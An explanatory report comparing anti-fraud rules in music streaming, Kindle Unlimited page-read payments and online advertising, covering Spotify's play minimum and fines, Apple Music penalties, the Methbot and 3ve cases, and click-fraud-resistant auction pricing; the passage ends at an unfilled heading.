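Apple appears to be the only large streaming service that has published a figure for how much its penalties reduced fraud. It introduced penalties in 2022 and reported 30% less manipulation in 2023, but nobody outside the company has checked the figure. Other services mostly publish how many plays they refused to pay for or how many tracks they removed, which measures their effort rather than how much fraud remains. The terms of each rule still show which schemes it makes unprofitable.

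### Spotify's 1,000-play minimum

Since April 2024, a track on Spotify has needed at least 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months to earn recording royalties. According to Spotify's *Track monetization eligibility*, a track also needs a minimum number of different listeners, which Spotify keeps secret so that people can't aim for it. Spotify checks eligibility every month, according to Label Worx's *How Spotify Royalty Calculations Work Regarding Minimum Stream Eligibility*. A track that qualifies earns royalties on all its plays that month, but Spotify never pays for plays from the months before it qualified. The rule doesn't apply to songwriting royalties.

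Spotify introduced the minimum mainly to address the earnings of rarely played acts, not to stop bots. CREATe's *Rethinking Royalties* (2023) treats those earnings, fraud and non-music tracks as separate problems that Spotify wanted to address. Spotify says in *Why don’t songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties* that tens of millions of tracks were earning an average of $0.02 a month. It argues that much of this money never reached anyone because labels and distributors usually require a balance of $2 to $50 before a withdrawal.

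Spotify puts these tracks' share of all plays at about 0.5%. The money stays in the royalty pool, as CMU (2023) explained when Spotify announced the rule, so other artists' recording royalties rise by about half a percent. A musician who was earning $1,000 gets an extra $5. (The company's figures don't quite fit together. Half a percent of a $10 billion pool is $50 million, but even 99 million tracks earning $0.24 a year would account for only $24 million.)

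*Spotify's Royalty Threshold Is Conscious Parallelism Reshaping the Music Business* (Castle, 2025) argues that the rule disproportionately harms independent musicians and smaller rights holders. Spotify's point about withdrawals is weakened by the fact that people withdraw money per account, not per track. An artist with 20 tracks that each get 900 plays a year would earn $54 from 18,000 plays at the 0.3 cents per play that Smith reported. That is more than the highest withdrawal minimum Spotify mentions, but the artist now gets nothing.

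According to a German paper on the website of miz, a music information centre, the rule treats artists with few plays as unprofessional, although play counts don't measure quality in jazz, niche genres or dialect songs. When a later report criticised the minimum, Spotify replied that people had misunderstood it and that it targets uploads such as short clips and accidental uploads, according to RouteNote's *Why Spotify says its 1,000-stream rule is fairer than it looks*. Many of the affected tracks probably fit that description, but the rule also applies to a dialect song that 900 people chose to play.

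### Would the minimum have stopped Smith?

Prosecutors say Smith's scheme ended in 2024, the year the minimum took effect, so his case is not a direct test of it, but the public totals allow an estimate. Smith counted 4 billion plays on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music from the start of 2019 to February 2024, or about 780 million a year. Stereogum reported that he had posted hundreds of thousands of generated tracks.

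There is no public data on how he divided his plays among the four services. An equal split would give Spotify 195 million plays a year. The true split was probably uneven, at least at times, since prosecutors counted 80.9 million plays on YouTube Music in April 2023, more than his monthly average on all four services combined. The table therefore also includes a lower and a higher share for Spotify. The calculations assume that he played every track equally often and kept them all online all year.

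| Tracks in use | Yearly plays per track if Spotify had 10% of plays | If Spotify had 25% | If Spotify had 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 1,560 | 3,900 | 6,240 |
| 100,000 | 780 | 1,950 | 3,120 |
| 200,000 | 390 | 975 | 1,560 |
| 400,000 | 195 | 488 | 780 |

With an equal split, Smith would have fallen below the minimum if he used more than 195,000 tracks. "Hundreds of thousands" could mean 200,000 or 900,000, and he may have used fewer tracks at once than the total he posted. The rule might therefore have cut off all his recording royalties from Spotify or none of them.

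That calculation is unrealistic because it treats his behaviour as fixed, and his emails show him adjusting to the services' controls. Pro-rata payment rewards total plays, so he could have earned the same amount from fewer tracks. A track needs fewer than three plays a day to reach the minimum. The secret minimum number of listeners would probably not have stopped him, since he ran more than a thousand accounts at once. Spotify says it added that requirement to stop people from qualifying by playing a track hundreds of times themselves.

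The wait before a track qualifies would have cost him more. If his Spotify plays had been split equally among 100,000 tracks, each new track would have had about 163 plays a month and reached 1,000 in its seventh month. At 0.3 cents a play, the six unpaid months would have cost him about $2.90 per track, or $290,000 for the whole catalogue. That is about half of the $585,000 he would otherwise have earned from Spotify in the first year. The minimum works like an upload fee of up to $3 per track, which new artists with real listeners also pay.

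### Penalties for fake plays

Spotify pays no royalties on the artificial streams it detects and leaves them out of charts and public play counts, according to its *Artificial Streaming*. Since April 1, 2024, it has also charged labels and distributors for the worst cases. The charge is €10 per track for each month in which Spotify flags the track, according to the distributor FUGA. Spotify's *Artificial streaming and paid 3rd-party services that guarantee streams* limits the charge to "very high rates" of artificial streaming. According to *What happens when Spotify fines a track for artificial streaming*, by the distributor Random Sounds, the charge applies when more than 90% of a track's plays in a month are fake.

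Spotify wanted the charge to discourage distributors from working with known bad actors, but distributors commonly pass it on to their customers. TuneCore takes the money from the account holder's balance or payment method, whether that person is a fraudster or a musician. The charge therefore costs TuneCore little as long as its customers pay.

A flat charge per track is hardest on somebody who spreads fake plays across many tracks. Suppose Smith had used 100,000 tracks and sent a quarter of his plays to Spotify. Each track would have earned him about 49 cents a month there. Assuming the €10 charge is about $11, Spotify would have needed to flag only about 4% of the tracks each month for the charges to cancel out what the rest earned. If he had spread the same plays over 200 tracks, each would have earned $244 a month, and Spotify would have needed to flag about 96% of them. The charge therefore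 counteracts the main advantage that generated music gave Smith, if Spotify detects the plays and the distributor can collect the money.

Apple Music bases its penalty on the royalties that fake plays would have earned, not on the number of tracks. In 2022 it began deducting 5% to 25% of that amount, on top of refusing to pay for the plays. Music In Africa's *Apple Music flags 2 billion fraudulent streams amid AI audio surge* reported that Apple raised the range to 10% to 50% in February 2026. At the top rate, somebody who faked $1 million in royalties would get none of it and owe $500,000.

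Even that penalty may not make fraud unprofitable by itself. If Apple catches a fraction q of the fake plays and fines a fraction f of their value, the operator's expected gain on each dollar of royalties, before costs, is

(1 − q) − q × f

This is negative only if q is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + f). At the old top rate of 25%, Apple had to catch 80% of fake plays before cheating lost money on average. At the new top rate, it has to catch about 67%. Subscription fees lower these thresholds somewhat. Apple has not said what share it catches, and it presumably doesn't know.

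### Did fraud fall at Apple?

Apple vice president Oliver Schusser said the company identified and refused to pay for as many as 2 billion fraudulent plays in 2025. Ross (2026) put their value at around $17 million, or about 0.85 cents each, in *Apple Music says it demonetised two billion "fraudulent" music streams last year*. The distributor RouteNote said they made up less than 0.5% of listening on Apple Music. Apple's *Measuring Impact* puts this kind of manipulation at "well below 1%", among the lowest rates in the industry.

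Deezer's measured share, 8%, is at least 16 times Apple Music's. Apple Music has no ad-supported free tier, so a bot operator has to obtain paid accounts, which may explain part of the gap. The two companies also use different detection methods, and neither publishes how many fake plays it misses.

*Apple Music Doubles Fines for Streaming Fraud to 10%–50%*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports the 30% fall in 2023. The timing fits, since the formal penalties began the year before. But the figure comes from Apple, which imposed the penalties, and it can only cover manipulation that Apple detected. Operators may have evaded its detectors. They may also have moved their bots to other services, which would have lowered Apple's number without reducing fraud overall. Smith used four services at once, so he could easily have moved plays between them.

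A stronger test would compare services that introduced penalties with similar ones that didn't, using the same detection method for all. An outside auditor could also check a random sample of accounts to estimate how much fraud each service missed. No service has published such a comparison or audit.

Schusser said the growth of AI-generated content was a main reason for the higher fines. Apple now has models that recognise generated tracks, and it removes a generated song when most of its plays are manipulated. *Measuring Impact* describes this removal as automatic, but adds that a person reviews every suspected case before Apple takes anything down. Presumably the software selects the songs and an employee confirms the decision.

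### When somebody else's bots play the song

These penalties apply to a track even if the artist had nothing to do with the bots. EmuBands' *How to Avoid Spotify Penalty Fines* reports cases in which somebody added genuine artists' songs to playlists that used bots, and the artists found out only when they received a €10 fine. EmuBands is a distributor that passes on the fines, so it has no obvious reason to invent such cases, but it doesn't say how many there were.

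Other artists pay for fake plays without realising it. In *The proliferation of disingenuous music marketing & playlisting services*, DistroKid founder Kaplan (2021) described a typical offer, in which a legitimate-looking marketing service or publicist promises more plays for $300. Kaplan wrote it after Spotify had removed music by customers of every distributor, but before the fines were introduced.

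If Random Sounds is right about the 90% limit, small artists are much more exposed to the charge than successful ones. If a playlist's bots add 1,000 plays in a month to a song with 100 real plays, 91% of its plays are fake and the artist owes €10, but the same bots would make up only 9% of plays for a song with 10,000 real ones, so there would be no charge. At 0.3 cents a play, an artist with 100 real plays a month would need about three years to earn €10 from that song, even if the plays qualified for royalties.

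Having a track removed can hurt an artist more than the fine. Spotify says it doesn't want artificial streams to have any negative effect on legitimate ones, and it reserves complete removal for tracks that seem to exist mainly to collect fake plays. Some distributors are stricter. TuneCore removes tracks with a high percentage of fraudulent plays from every streaming and download platform and doesn't let the customer upload them again. Bots on Spotify can therefore cost an artist the income from Apple Music, even if Apple Music never complained. People can also use bots to get a competitor's track removed, and the CNM listed harming competitors among the motives for faking plays.

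Distributors' replies to innocent artists vary. When customers ask TuneCore why they owe a penalty for plays they didn't buy, it answers that Spotify's fraud team identified a high number of artificial plays. On another page, TuneCore acknowledges that a service may remove music even if the artist did nothing deliberate, and says its penalty notices include a possible way to appeal. FUGA lets a client leave a flagged track online but warns that the charge may recur every month if the fake plays continue. Spotify asks artists to report suspicious playlists to it or their distributor.

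An artist generally appeals through the distributor. AWAL's *Spotify Artificial Activity Appeals Process* sets out one version:

1. The artist fills in a form that lists recent marketing, with dates, places, screenshots and the names of any agencies involved.
2. AWAL reviews the information and submits it to Spotify, which makes the decision. This typically takes about four weeks, and asking for news earlier may cause a delay.
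3. If the appeal succeeds, AWAL delivers the release to the service again and removes the "strike" from the artist's account. If it fails, the release stays offline and the strike remains.

The form suits an artist who hired a dubious promoter and can describe the campaign, but an artist whose song turned up on a bot playlist has no campaign to document and must show that they did nothing. Saving Country Music's *Streaming Protection for Spotify Tunecore* (2025), a guide for artists, advises asking the distributor for the dates, territories and sources of the flagged plays, and says distributors often back down when they can't provide these details.

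Artists have a fair claim to that evidence, but Smith made the same demand when a service accused him in 2019. If a service tells an innocent musician exactly which signs led it to flag the plays, it has to assume that fraudsters will learn them too. Apple avoids some of this difficulty by sending labels and distributors daily reports of flagged plays and of music under review, so they can intervene before a removal. Publishing how many appeals succeed would also help, because nobody outside the companies can otherwise tell how often they punish the wrong person, and it would reveal nothing about detection methods.

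### Noise recordings and generated music

Spotify's limits on noise recordings dealt with a problem that involved real listeners. Many people play rain or white noise for hours while they sleep. Because a play counts after 30 seconds, uploaders could earn the most by cutting the noise into very short tracks. In 2024 Spotify stopped paying for noise tracks shorter than two minutes and cut the rate for longer ones by 80%, according to Soundrop's *Spotify monetization eligibility and sales reports*. The limits cover white noise, nature and machine sounds, sound effects, silence and ASMR without speech, as Fortune (2023) reported. (Harbottle & Lewis' *How Spotify and Deezer are changing the streaming payment model* describes the change as a two-minute listening requirement, but Spotify's own statement refers to the length of the track.)

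A listener could previously play 960 tracks of 30 seconds each in eight hours. With two-minute tracks, the number falls to 240, and at a fifth of the normal rate those earn as much as 48 ordinary plays, so the uploader's income drops by 95%. This figure follows from the payout terms and doesn't depend on claims about detection. Uploaders may not have given up, however, because the categories Spotify named leave out some generated music, such as piano music for sleeping.

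Spotify has responded to generated music mostly by limiting recommendations. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026) describes badges for AI-generated artists and a plan to keep their music out of recommended playlists. In October 2026 Spotify said it had excluded more than 50 million tracks from recommendations that year because it considered them spam or "slop". EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) notes that many of these tracks may still be on the service.

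Spotify also said it had removed more than 75 million tracks, but didn't say over what period. It had published the same number in September 2025 for the preceding 12 months, so the newer statement may not include any additional removals. The count doesn't show how many fake plays the tracks had.

### Deezer and SoundCloud

Deezer and Universal Music announced what they called artist-centric payment in September 2023, starting in France. Payments still come from a common pool, but plays get double weight if the artist has at least 1,000 plays a month from at least 500 different listeners. Plays also get double weight if listeners look for the song themselves instead of hearing it through a recommendation. Deezer also took noise recordings out of the pool and announced its cap of 1,000 counted plays per user each month.

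The cap limits what any one account can earn, as the previous section's calculations show. The weighting is less clearly helpful, because its threshold excludes small frauds from the higher rate but rewards larger ones unless Deezer detects them first. The Danish executive's 69 accounts were too few to reach the required 500 listeners. Smith's planned 1,040 accounts would have reached it, and each of his fake plays would have counted double. A bot can also search for a song by name.

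Deezer does not pay for the fake plays it finds, and it keeps generated tracks out of its recommendations. It has published more data than its competitors, but its 8% fraud figure for 2025 was measured after these changes, so it doesn't show whether they reduced fraud.

SoundCloud has gone further in changing the formula. Since April 2021, it has used a user-centric method, which it calls fan-powered royalties, to pay independent artists who earn money directly through its service. Warner Music joined in 2022. The amount a listener contributes to an artist depends on any subscription they have, the advertisements they hear and how they divide their listening time among artists. Someone who pays full price for a bot account should therefore lose money on it.

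SoundCloud promoted user-centric payment as fairer to artists with loyal fans. Public discussion of the results has focused on who earns more rather than how many plays are fake, so the best available real-world trial of this system provides little evidence about fraud. Musicians who buy fake plays to look popular don't need to recover the cost in royalties, and this practice has survived the change, since the Brazilian site Boom de Seguidores sold plays on SoundCloud as well as on Spotify.

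### The songwriters' share

The MLC can refuse to pay songwriting royalties on manipulated plays, and it halted Smith's payments in 2023. It has since announced a partnership with the fraud-detection company Beatdapp to strengthen its checks. The announcement does not include figures for the money withheld.

The MLC can withhold only a small part of what a fraudster earns, because about four-fifths of Spotify's payout goes to recordings, which the MLC doesn't handle. Withholding is more useful as a warning to the companies that pay for recordings, but only if they hear about it and respond.

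A proposal by American publishers and songwriters could change who pays for fake plays. They are asking the US Copyright Royalty Board, which sets mechanical rates, to make services pay the greatest of four amounts from 2028 to 2032: 20% of revenue, 40% of what they pay record labels, $2.40 per subscriber each month, or $0.004 per play. Music Business Worldwide's *Here’s exactly what Amazon, Spotify, Apple and other streaming services want* (2026) reports that Amazon wants lower rates than today's, while the other services want to keep the 2027 rates.

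The per-play amount would exceed the per-subscriber amount once customers averaged more than 600 plays a month. If it were also the largest of the four, each additional fake play that a service failed to detect would cost it 0.4 cents instead of reducing what other songwriters get per play. Under the shared pool, the company best placed to find bots loses almost nothing when it misses them. The publishers' proposal would address that weakness, although they are asking for higher pay and did not present it as a measure against fraud.

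### Kindle Unlimited, where the cheating changed form

Amazon's e-book subscription, Kindle Unlimited, pays authors from a shared monthly pool, much as streaming services pay musicians. When it opened in July 2014, each borrowed book earned an equal share once the reader had passed 10% of it. By early 2015 that share was around $1.35. A 20-page booklet earned as much as a long novel, and its reader reached 10% on the second page. People uploaded large numbers of very short books, and honest novelists had a reason to publish in instalments.

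From July 1, 2015, Amazon paid about half a cent for each page read, using a standard page so that large type and wide spacing would not raise the count. The booklet now earned about 10 cents. Very long books became a better way to cheat than very short ones. Amazon estimated the pages read from the furthest point a reader had reached, so some uploaders put links at the front of their books to send readers straight to the back. Others padded their books with old stories and other filler.

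Amazon responded in 2016 by capping payment at 3,000 pages per reader per book. At half a cent a page, a fake reader who "finished" a 3,000-page book could still generate $15, more than the $9.99 monthly cost of the account. In 2017 Amazon brought arbitration cases against people it accused of inflating page counts, and in 2018 it restricted the extra material that authors could add to a book.

Amazon has not published how much money cheats took under each rule, so it is uncertain whether the total fell. It is much clearer that the form of cheating changed. Paying per page ended the advantage of the booklets because Amazon no longer paid equally for unequal amounts of reading. But people could also run up page counts without reading. A streaming service that replaced its 30-second rule with payment per minute would face the same problem, since bots can play a track to the end.

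### Checking who uploads, and sharing what companies know

Since a banned uploader can move to another distributor, music companies have also tried to control access to the payout system. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, whose founding members include Spotify, brings together services, distributors and other music companies. Its membership has more than doubled since 2025, to over 35 organisations, and it now also covers songwriting fraud, according to GEMA's *Music Fight Fraud Alliance Elects New Leaders and Welcomes 12 New Members*. The distributor Identity Music said when it joined that the alliance maintains a shared database of signs of fraud with the National Cyber-Forensics and Training Alliance, which members can use to investigate suspicious activity.

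In September 2026 the record industry group IFPI launched the Streaming Integrity Initiative, which focuses on distributors. Houghton (2026), in *IFPI unites CD Baby, Sony, UMG & More To Fight AI Streams*, lists its five commitments:

- verify the identity and rights of the people who upload music
- check recordings for copying, false credits and AI-related risks before release
- investigate suspicious rises in plays and act against repeat offenders
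- share data with other companies where the law permits, so that banned people can't simply move
- audit and update their anti-fraud systems regularly

The known cases suggest that sharing data matters more than checking identities. The Danish executive released his tracks under his own name, so he would have passed an identity check. The indictment doesn't describe Smith hiding his identity from distributors either. After one distributor threatened to remove his music, he worked with another. The second might have refused him if the first had shared its suspicions. Identity checks look more useful against someone like the Brazilian suspect, who allegedly used forged documents.

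Houghton is premature in calling anonymous distribution with few checks "officially over", because DistroKid, which handles an estimated 30% to 40% of new music uploads worldwide, was not among the 24 organisations that signed. Neither were TuneCore, UnitedMasters and several others, though some of the absent companies belong to the older alliance. Universal Music, which did sign, sued DistroKid the same week over alleged copyright infringement and mass uploads of unauthorised AI-generated content. No streaming service signed, although IFPI argues on its campaign site, Keep Music Sound, that services and distributors must act together to stop fraud at scale.

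Shared records also make mistakes more harmful. If one distributor wrongly flags an artist, the artist can currently switch to another, which is also how Smith got around being flagged. If companies share names but not appeal results, a mistake over one bot playlist could shut an innocent musician out of most of the market. The published commitments, as Houghton lists them, include no common appeal process.

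The initiative is less than three months old, so it has no results yet. In the table, "terms" means the effect follows from the rule itself, and "company claim" means only the company involved has reported an effect.

| Rule | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotify's 1,000-play minimum | Income from huge catalogues with a few plays per track | Bots that concentrate on fewer tracks | Terms; no published effect on fraud |
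| Spotify's €10 charge | Detected fake plays spread over many tracks | Undetected plays; charges that nobody can collect | Terms; no published effect on fraud |
| Spotify's limits on noise | Very short noise tracks | Other background music | Terms are strong evidence of lower pay per hour |
| Keeping generated music out of recommendations | Accidental audiences for bulk uploads | Bots that play chosen tracks | Counts of excluded tracks, not of fraud |
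| Apple Music's fines | Large frauds that Apple usually catches | Undetected plays; moving bots to other services | Company claim of a 30% fall in 2023 |
| Deezer's weighting and cap | High earnings from a single account | Many accounts with moderate activity | Terms; detailed data, but no test of the rule |
| SoundCloud's user-centric payment | Profit from bot accounts bought at full price | Hijacked accounts; plays bought for appearances | Theory; no published effect on fraud |
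| Withholding by the MLC | Mechanical royalties on manipulated plays | Recording royalties, which are most of the money | One documented case |
| Kindle Unlimited's payment per page | Profit from very short books | Padded books and pages that nobody read | Well-documented change in form; total unknown |
| Identity checks and shared data | False names; moving to another distributor | Companies that don't take part | Too early for the 2026 initiative |

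## What has worked against fake clicks on advertisements?

Advertisers pay for fake clicks directly, so they have both a reason and a way to notice them. A company that pays for 1,000 clicks and gets no customers knows something is wrong, whereas a musician who loses $20 to bots sees only that the month's income was low. Even so, between 2014 and 2018, two schemes took more than $36 million from the advertising industry by sending fake visitors to fake web pages.

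### Who pays for a fake click

A website owner usually sells advertising space through intermediaries, which collect money from advertisers, keep a commission and pass on the rest. Advertisers pay per view (an "impression"), per click, or per sale or other action. *Click Fraud*, Wilbur and Zhu's economic model of search advertising from the late 2000s, describes two main reasons for faking clicks. Companies click a rival's ads to exhaust its budget, and website owners click the ads on their own pages to raise their income, which is more like streaming fraud.

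Each fake click on an advertisement adds to the advertiser's bill, whereas a streaming subscriber pays the same monthly fee however many bots there are, and other musicians bear the loss. The advertiser can also compare its bill with its sales. Wilbur and Zhu cite a hotel chain whose search ads cost $2.76 per reservation when people had searched for its brand, but $61.71 when they had used general terms.

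That gap had nothing to do with fraud, however, so a poor sales rate can't prove that visitors were fake. In 2005 Dave Hills, who ran the search company LookSmart, realised that the visitors it sent to advertisers weren't buying. Some of the traffic was fraudulent and some was just low quality, according to InternetNews' *A Head Above the Clickfraud Tide*. Cleaning up the traffic halved the company's revenue that year.

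Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, suggested in 2006 that the market would correct itself because advertisers would pay less for bad clicks. He called this "a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen". Wilbur and Zhu's model partly supports him. If advertisers know that 20% of clicks are fake, they lower their bids by 20% and spend the same amount in total.

When advertisers lower their bids to account for fake clicks, honest website owners lose income. Suppose an advertiser values a real click at $1 and knows that 200 of every 1,000 clicks are fake. It offers 80 cents per click and pays $800 for all 1,000, the same amount it would have paid for the 800 real clicks without fraud. The sites that delivered the real clicks now receive only $640 before commission, and the fraudulent sites receive the other $160. Bot plays dilute royalties in the same way under pro-rata payment.

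The correction also requires advertisers to know how many clicks are fake. Wilbur and Zhu find that when advertisers don't know this, a search engine can lose or gain from fraud. If several advertisers bid similar amounts for the same search term, they cut their budgets as a precaution. If one advertiser profits far more than its rivals, it may prefer to pay for the fake clicks, and the search engine keeps the extra money. Wilbur and Zhu therefore suggest that a neutral third party audit the search engines' fraud detection.

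### Methbot and 3ve

Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian national, ran Media Methane, a company that other advertising networks paid to place ads, mostly videos, on publishers' websites. The company instead loaded the ads on blank pages and reported that the pages belonged to publishers such as the New York Times. Programs on rented servers viewed the ads, imitating people by moving a mouse, scrolling and stopping videos midway. Zhukov also leased hundreds of thousands of internet addresses and registered them falsely so that the servers looked like home computers.

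The scheme that the industry calls Methbot ran on rented servers. A second scheme, 3ve, instead used ordinary people's computers, on which malware had installed hidden browsers without the owners' knowledge.

| | Methbot | 3ve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | September 2014 to December 2016 | December 2015 to October 2018 |
| Source of fake visitors | More than 2,000 servers | More than 1.7 million infected computers |
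| Publishers' domains imitated | More than 6,000 | More than 86,000 |
| Paid by businesses | More than $7 million | More than $29 million |

The Methbot counts come from *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*, which the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York published in November 2021. They are slightly higher than those in the office's 2018 announcement of the charges, *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*. Prosecutors say each scheme faked billions of ad views. Even if Methbot faked only two billion, businesses paid less than 0.4 cents for each, close to the 0.3 cents Smith reported per play, and the operators, like him, needed enormous volume. 3ve took in about $17 per infected computer over nearly three years, so no single machine had to look especially busy.

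A jury convicted Zhukov in May 2021 of wire fraud, money laundering and conspiracy to commit both. *Russian Cybercriminal Convicted of Defrauding American Companies of Millions of Dollars*, the prosecutors' account of the verdict, lists victims on both sides of the advertising market, including the New York Times, Nestle Purina and a children's hospital in Texas. Judge Eric Komitee sentenced him to 10 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3,827,493. Prosecutors said he had kept 75% of the proceeds, more than $4.8 million.

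Zhukov maintained that he had developed AI tools for an "absolutely legal" advertising business, according to The Record's *King of Fraud sentenced to 10 years in prison* (2021). On appeal, he argued that some customers had wanted non-human visitors, for example to raise their websites' ratings. In *United States v. Zhukov* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit found no convincing evidence of this and upheld the judgment. It also accepted the trial judge's loss figure of $7.6 million, which was based on advertising traffic from Methbot's internet addresses.

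Smith took a similar amount and was sentenced to 18 months. Zhukov went to trial and was convicted on four counts, while Smith pleaded guilty to one with a five-year maximum, so the difference in their sentences doesn't show that courts consider fake ad views worse than fake plays.

Two Kazakh citizens, Sergey Ovsyannikov and Yevgeniy Timchenko, pleaded guilty over 3ve in September 2019. Ovsyannikov led its development and had also given Methbot's operators technical help, according to the prosecutors' announcement *Two Kazakh Cybercriminals Plead Guilty in Global Digital Advertising Fraud*. Courts have since sentenced both men. A third defendant, Aleksandr Isaev, was still at large in May 2022.

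Prosecutors said the defendants in both schemes "faked both the users and the webpages". Smith's generated songs and bot accounts follow the same pattern, but Methbot began four years before he used AI-generated music. Its operators didn't need content, because advertisers relied on the address the seller reported and no person looked at the page. Smith needed recordings because streaming services store and play the files themselves. Generative AI is therefore most useful to a fraudster when the content has to exist and pass some inspection.

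### Machine-written sites

Someone who wants advertising income can now fill their own site with machine-written articles and sell ad space under its real name, rather than impersonate a newspaper. The industry calls sites that exist mainly to carry ads "made for advertising". Their visitors may be bots or people who followed a misleading link. If the visitors are people, the ad views are genuine, like real listeners' plays of a generated track.

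The Media Rating Council (MRC), the US body that accredits advertising measurement, has so far treated invalid traffic and site quality as separate questions. Invalid traffic is the industry's term for ad views and clicks that don't come from real, interested people. MediaPost's *MRC Releases Invalid Traffic Update, Includes Property-Level Reporting*, which covered the council's 2024 update to its standards, pointed out that AI-generated sites may not meet the criteria for invalid traffic. Ron Pinelli of the MRC said it wasn't yet taking a position on the quality of such sites. The update did ask measurement companies to report invalid traffic for whole sites and apps as well as for individual views. That could expose an operation whose separate views all look normal, just as adding up plays by payee would have exposed Smith.

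Nobody has published a reliable measurement of how much advertising money goes to machine-written sites. The council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists the spread of made-for-advertising sites as a risk but gives no figure. There are figures for automated visitors, but they measure traffic rather than spending. According to Digiday, DoubleVerify, which sells ad verification, counted 86% more routine bot traffic in the second half of 2024 than a year earlier, and more than 2 billion ad requests from it in a month. The company attributed the rise mainly to AI crawlers, which gather content and are not trying to earn anyone advertising money.

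An independent researcher could fill the gap by taking a random sample of ad spending, tracing it to individual sites and apps, and checking how many were machine-written. The researcher would also have to check separately whether the visitors were real, since both machine-written and professionally written sites can attract people or bots.

### Filtering before the bill

Advertising companies try to remove invalid traffic before they charge for it. They call this traffic "general" if it comes from crawlers and other bots that routine checks can identify, and "sophisticated" if it imitates people and takes more analysis to find.

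The simplest checks compare visitors against lists. Under guidance from the trade body IAB (2016), a visitor counts as a bot unless the browser name it reports is on an approved list and does not match a second list of known bots. The Media Rating Council (2024) added a requirement to filter invalid traffic from data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, except for legitimate users whose connections pass through them.

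These rules work well on bots that identify themselves, but neither would have stopped Methbot or 3ve. Methbot's programs were disguised as ordinary browsers, and its false address records hid the data centres. 3ve's traffic came from real homes and offices, and its operators checked whether security companies had flagged a particular computer.

Analysing behaviour is more promising. At Zhukov's trial, Dimitris Theodorakis of the security company White Ops explained how Zhukov's bots differed from people in their mouse movements, the times of day they were active and other details. Representatives of Google and three other companies also testified about the traffic. The evidence helped convict Zhukov, but only after his scheme had run for more than two years. Google says it is unlikely that all invalid traffic can be identified, because nobody can always know a user's identity or intent.

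Adalytics, an advertising research firm, used records from harmless web crawlers to show that advertising companies were serving ads to bots, including some that openly identified themselves. In a 2025 response, the Media Rating Council said that the companies it accredits must filter general invalid traffic after they serve an ad. An advertiser therefore may not have paid for an ad that was served to a bot. To find out, an auditor would have to match the bot's visits to the final invoices.

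Advertisers can't easily check search engines' fraud detection themselves, because search engines, like streaming services, can't explain their methods without helping fraudsters. Wilbur and Zhu note that an earlier researcher, Tuzhilin, called this the "fundamental problem" of preventing click fraud. An independent auditor who sees the methods in confidence would avoid part of this problem.

Public lists of authorised sellers help buyers avoid false websites. A publisher posts a file on its site naming the companies that may sell its advertising space, and a buyer can reject offers from anyone else. If the New York Times had posted such a list and buyers had checked it, they would have had good reason to turn Media Methane away. But the list doesn't show whether a site's visitors are real, so the owner of a machine-written site can fill it in truthfully and then send bots to the site.

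### Refunds, delayed payment and recovered money

Search engines normally refund advertisers who present evidence of fake clicks that the engine missed, according to Wilbur and Zhu. This helps companies that track their visitors closely, but does little for a small shop that doesn't know it is getting fake clicks. Google also paid $90 million in 2006 to settle a click-fraud lawsuit, *Lane's Gifts v. Google*.

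A refund compensates the advertiser but may take nothing from the fraudster. If the intermediary has already paid the website, it must recover the money or bear the loss. In the 3ve case, Switzerland transferred $15.1 million to the US government in 2022, as prosecutors announced in *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts*. They called it the largest international cybercrime recovery in the district's history. The transfer came more than three years after the arrests and equaled about half of what businesses had paid for the fake views.

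If ad networks delay payments, they don't have to recover the money that is still on hold when somebody notices the fraud. Methbot ran for about 27 months. If its income had been steady and every network had held payments for three months, the networks would have saved about 11% of the money. A longer delay would save more, but honest website owners would also wait longer to be paid. As with withholding royalties, detecting fraud quickly matters more than having the right to refuse payment.

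### A price that falls when clicks rise

A pricing formula can remove some of the damage from fake clicks without identifying any bots. In 2005, Immorlica, Jain and colleagues showed how to do this in the kind of auction search engines use (*Click Fraud Resistant Methods for Learning Click-Through Rates*).

Each advertiser bids an amount per click. The search engine multiplies the bid by its estimate of the ad's click-through rate, the probability that someone who sees the ad will click it. The ad with the highest result wins the space. If it gets a click, its owner pays

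price per click = runner-up's score ÷ winner's estimated click-through rate

*Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions* (2024) gives the same rule, so the basic design is still current.

Under this rule, the advertiser pays for a fake click immediately, but the click also raises the ad's estimated click-through rate, which makes later clicks cheaper. Immorlica and colleagues prove that these two effects cancel if the search engine estimates the rate from the number of views between clicks.

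In the simplest version, the estimate is one divided by the number of views since the previous click. Suppose the runner-up's score is 1 cent. A click after 100 views costs $1, and a click after 5 views costs 5 cents. No matter how many clicks there are or when they come, the gaps between them add up to the total number of views, so the advertiser pays about 1 cent per view.

If 1,000 real views produce 10 clicks, the bill is about $10. Suppose a bot then loads the ad 10 more times and clicks it every time. At a fixed price of $1 per click, the bill would double to $20. Under the formula, it rises to about $10.10, because there are now 1,010 views. The proof holds even if the attacker knows in advance when every real click will happen.

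Other sensible-looking estimates don't have this property. A search engine might instead use the share of clicks among the most recent views, up to some fixed number. An attacker can then alternate between clicking and not clicking, so that the estimate always lags behind. If λ is the real click-through rate, ε is the fraction of views that are fake and p is the runner-up's score, the advertiser's average cost per view becomes approximately

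p × (1/2 + 1/α) × ln(1 + α), where α = ε ÷ ((1 − ε) × λ)

If the real rate is 1% and a tenth of views are fake, that is 47% more than the advertiser should pay.

The theorem assumes one advertising space, the same winning advertiser throughout and a runner-up whose score doesn't change. Immorlica and colleagues consider this reasonable if bids change rarely and the top two scores aren't close. They ran no experiment, so the result doesn't show how much fraud a real search engine would prevent.

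It also leaves two gaps. A fake view still costs as much as it would under payment per view, so the formula wouldn't have helped against Methbot, which faked billions of views. And the theorem limits what the advertiser pays but doesn't determine which website gets the money. Suppose an advertising network used one estimate across many sites and paid each site for its own clicks. In the example, if the 10 fake clicks were spread evenly among the 10 real ones, the bot's operator would collect about half of the $10.10. The advertiser would still be protected, but honest websites would lose about half their income.

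### Paying per sale

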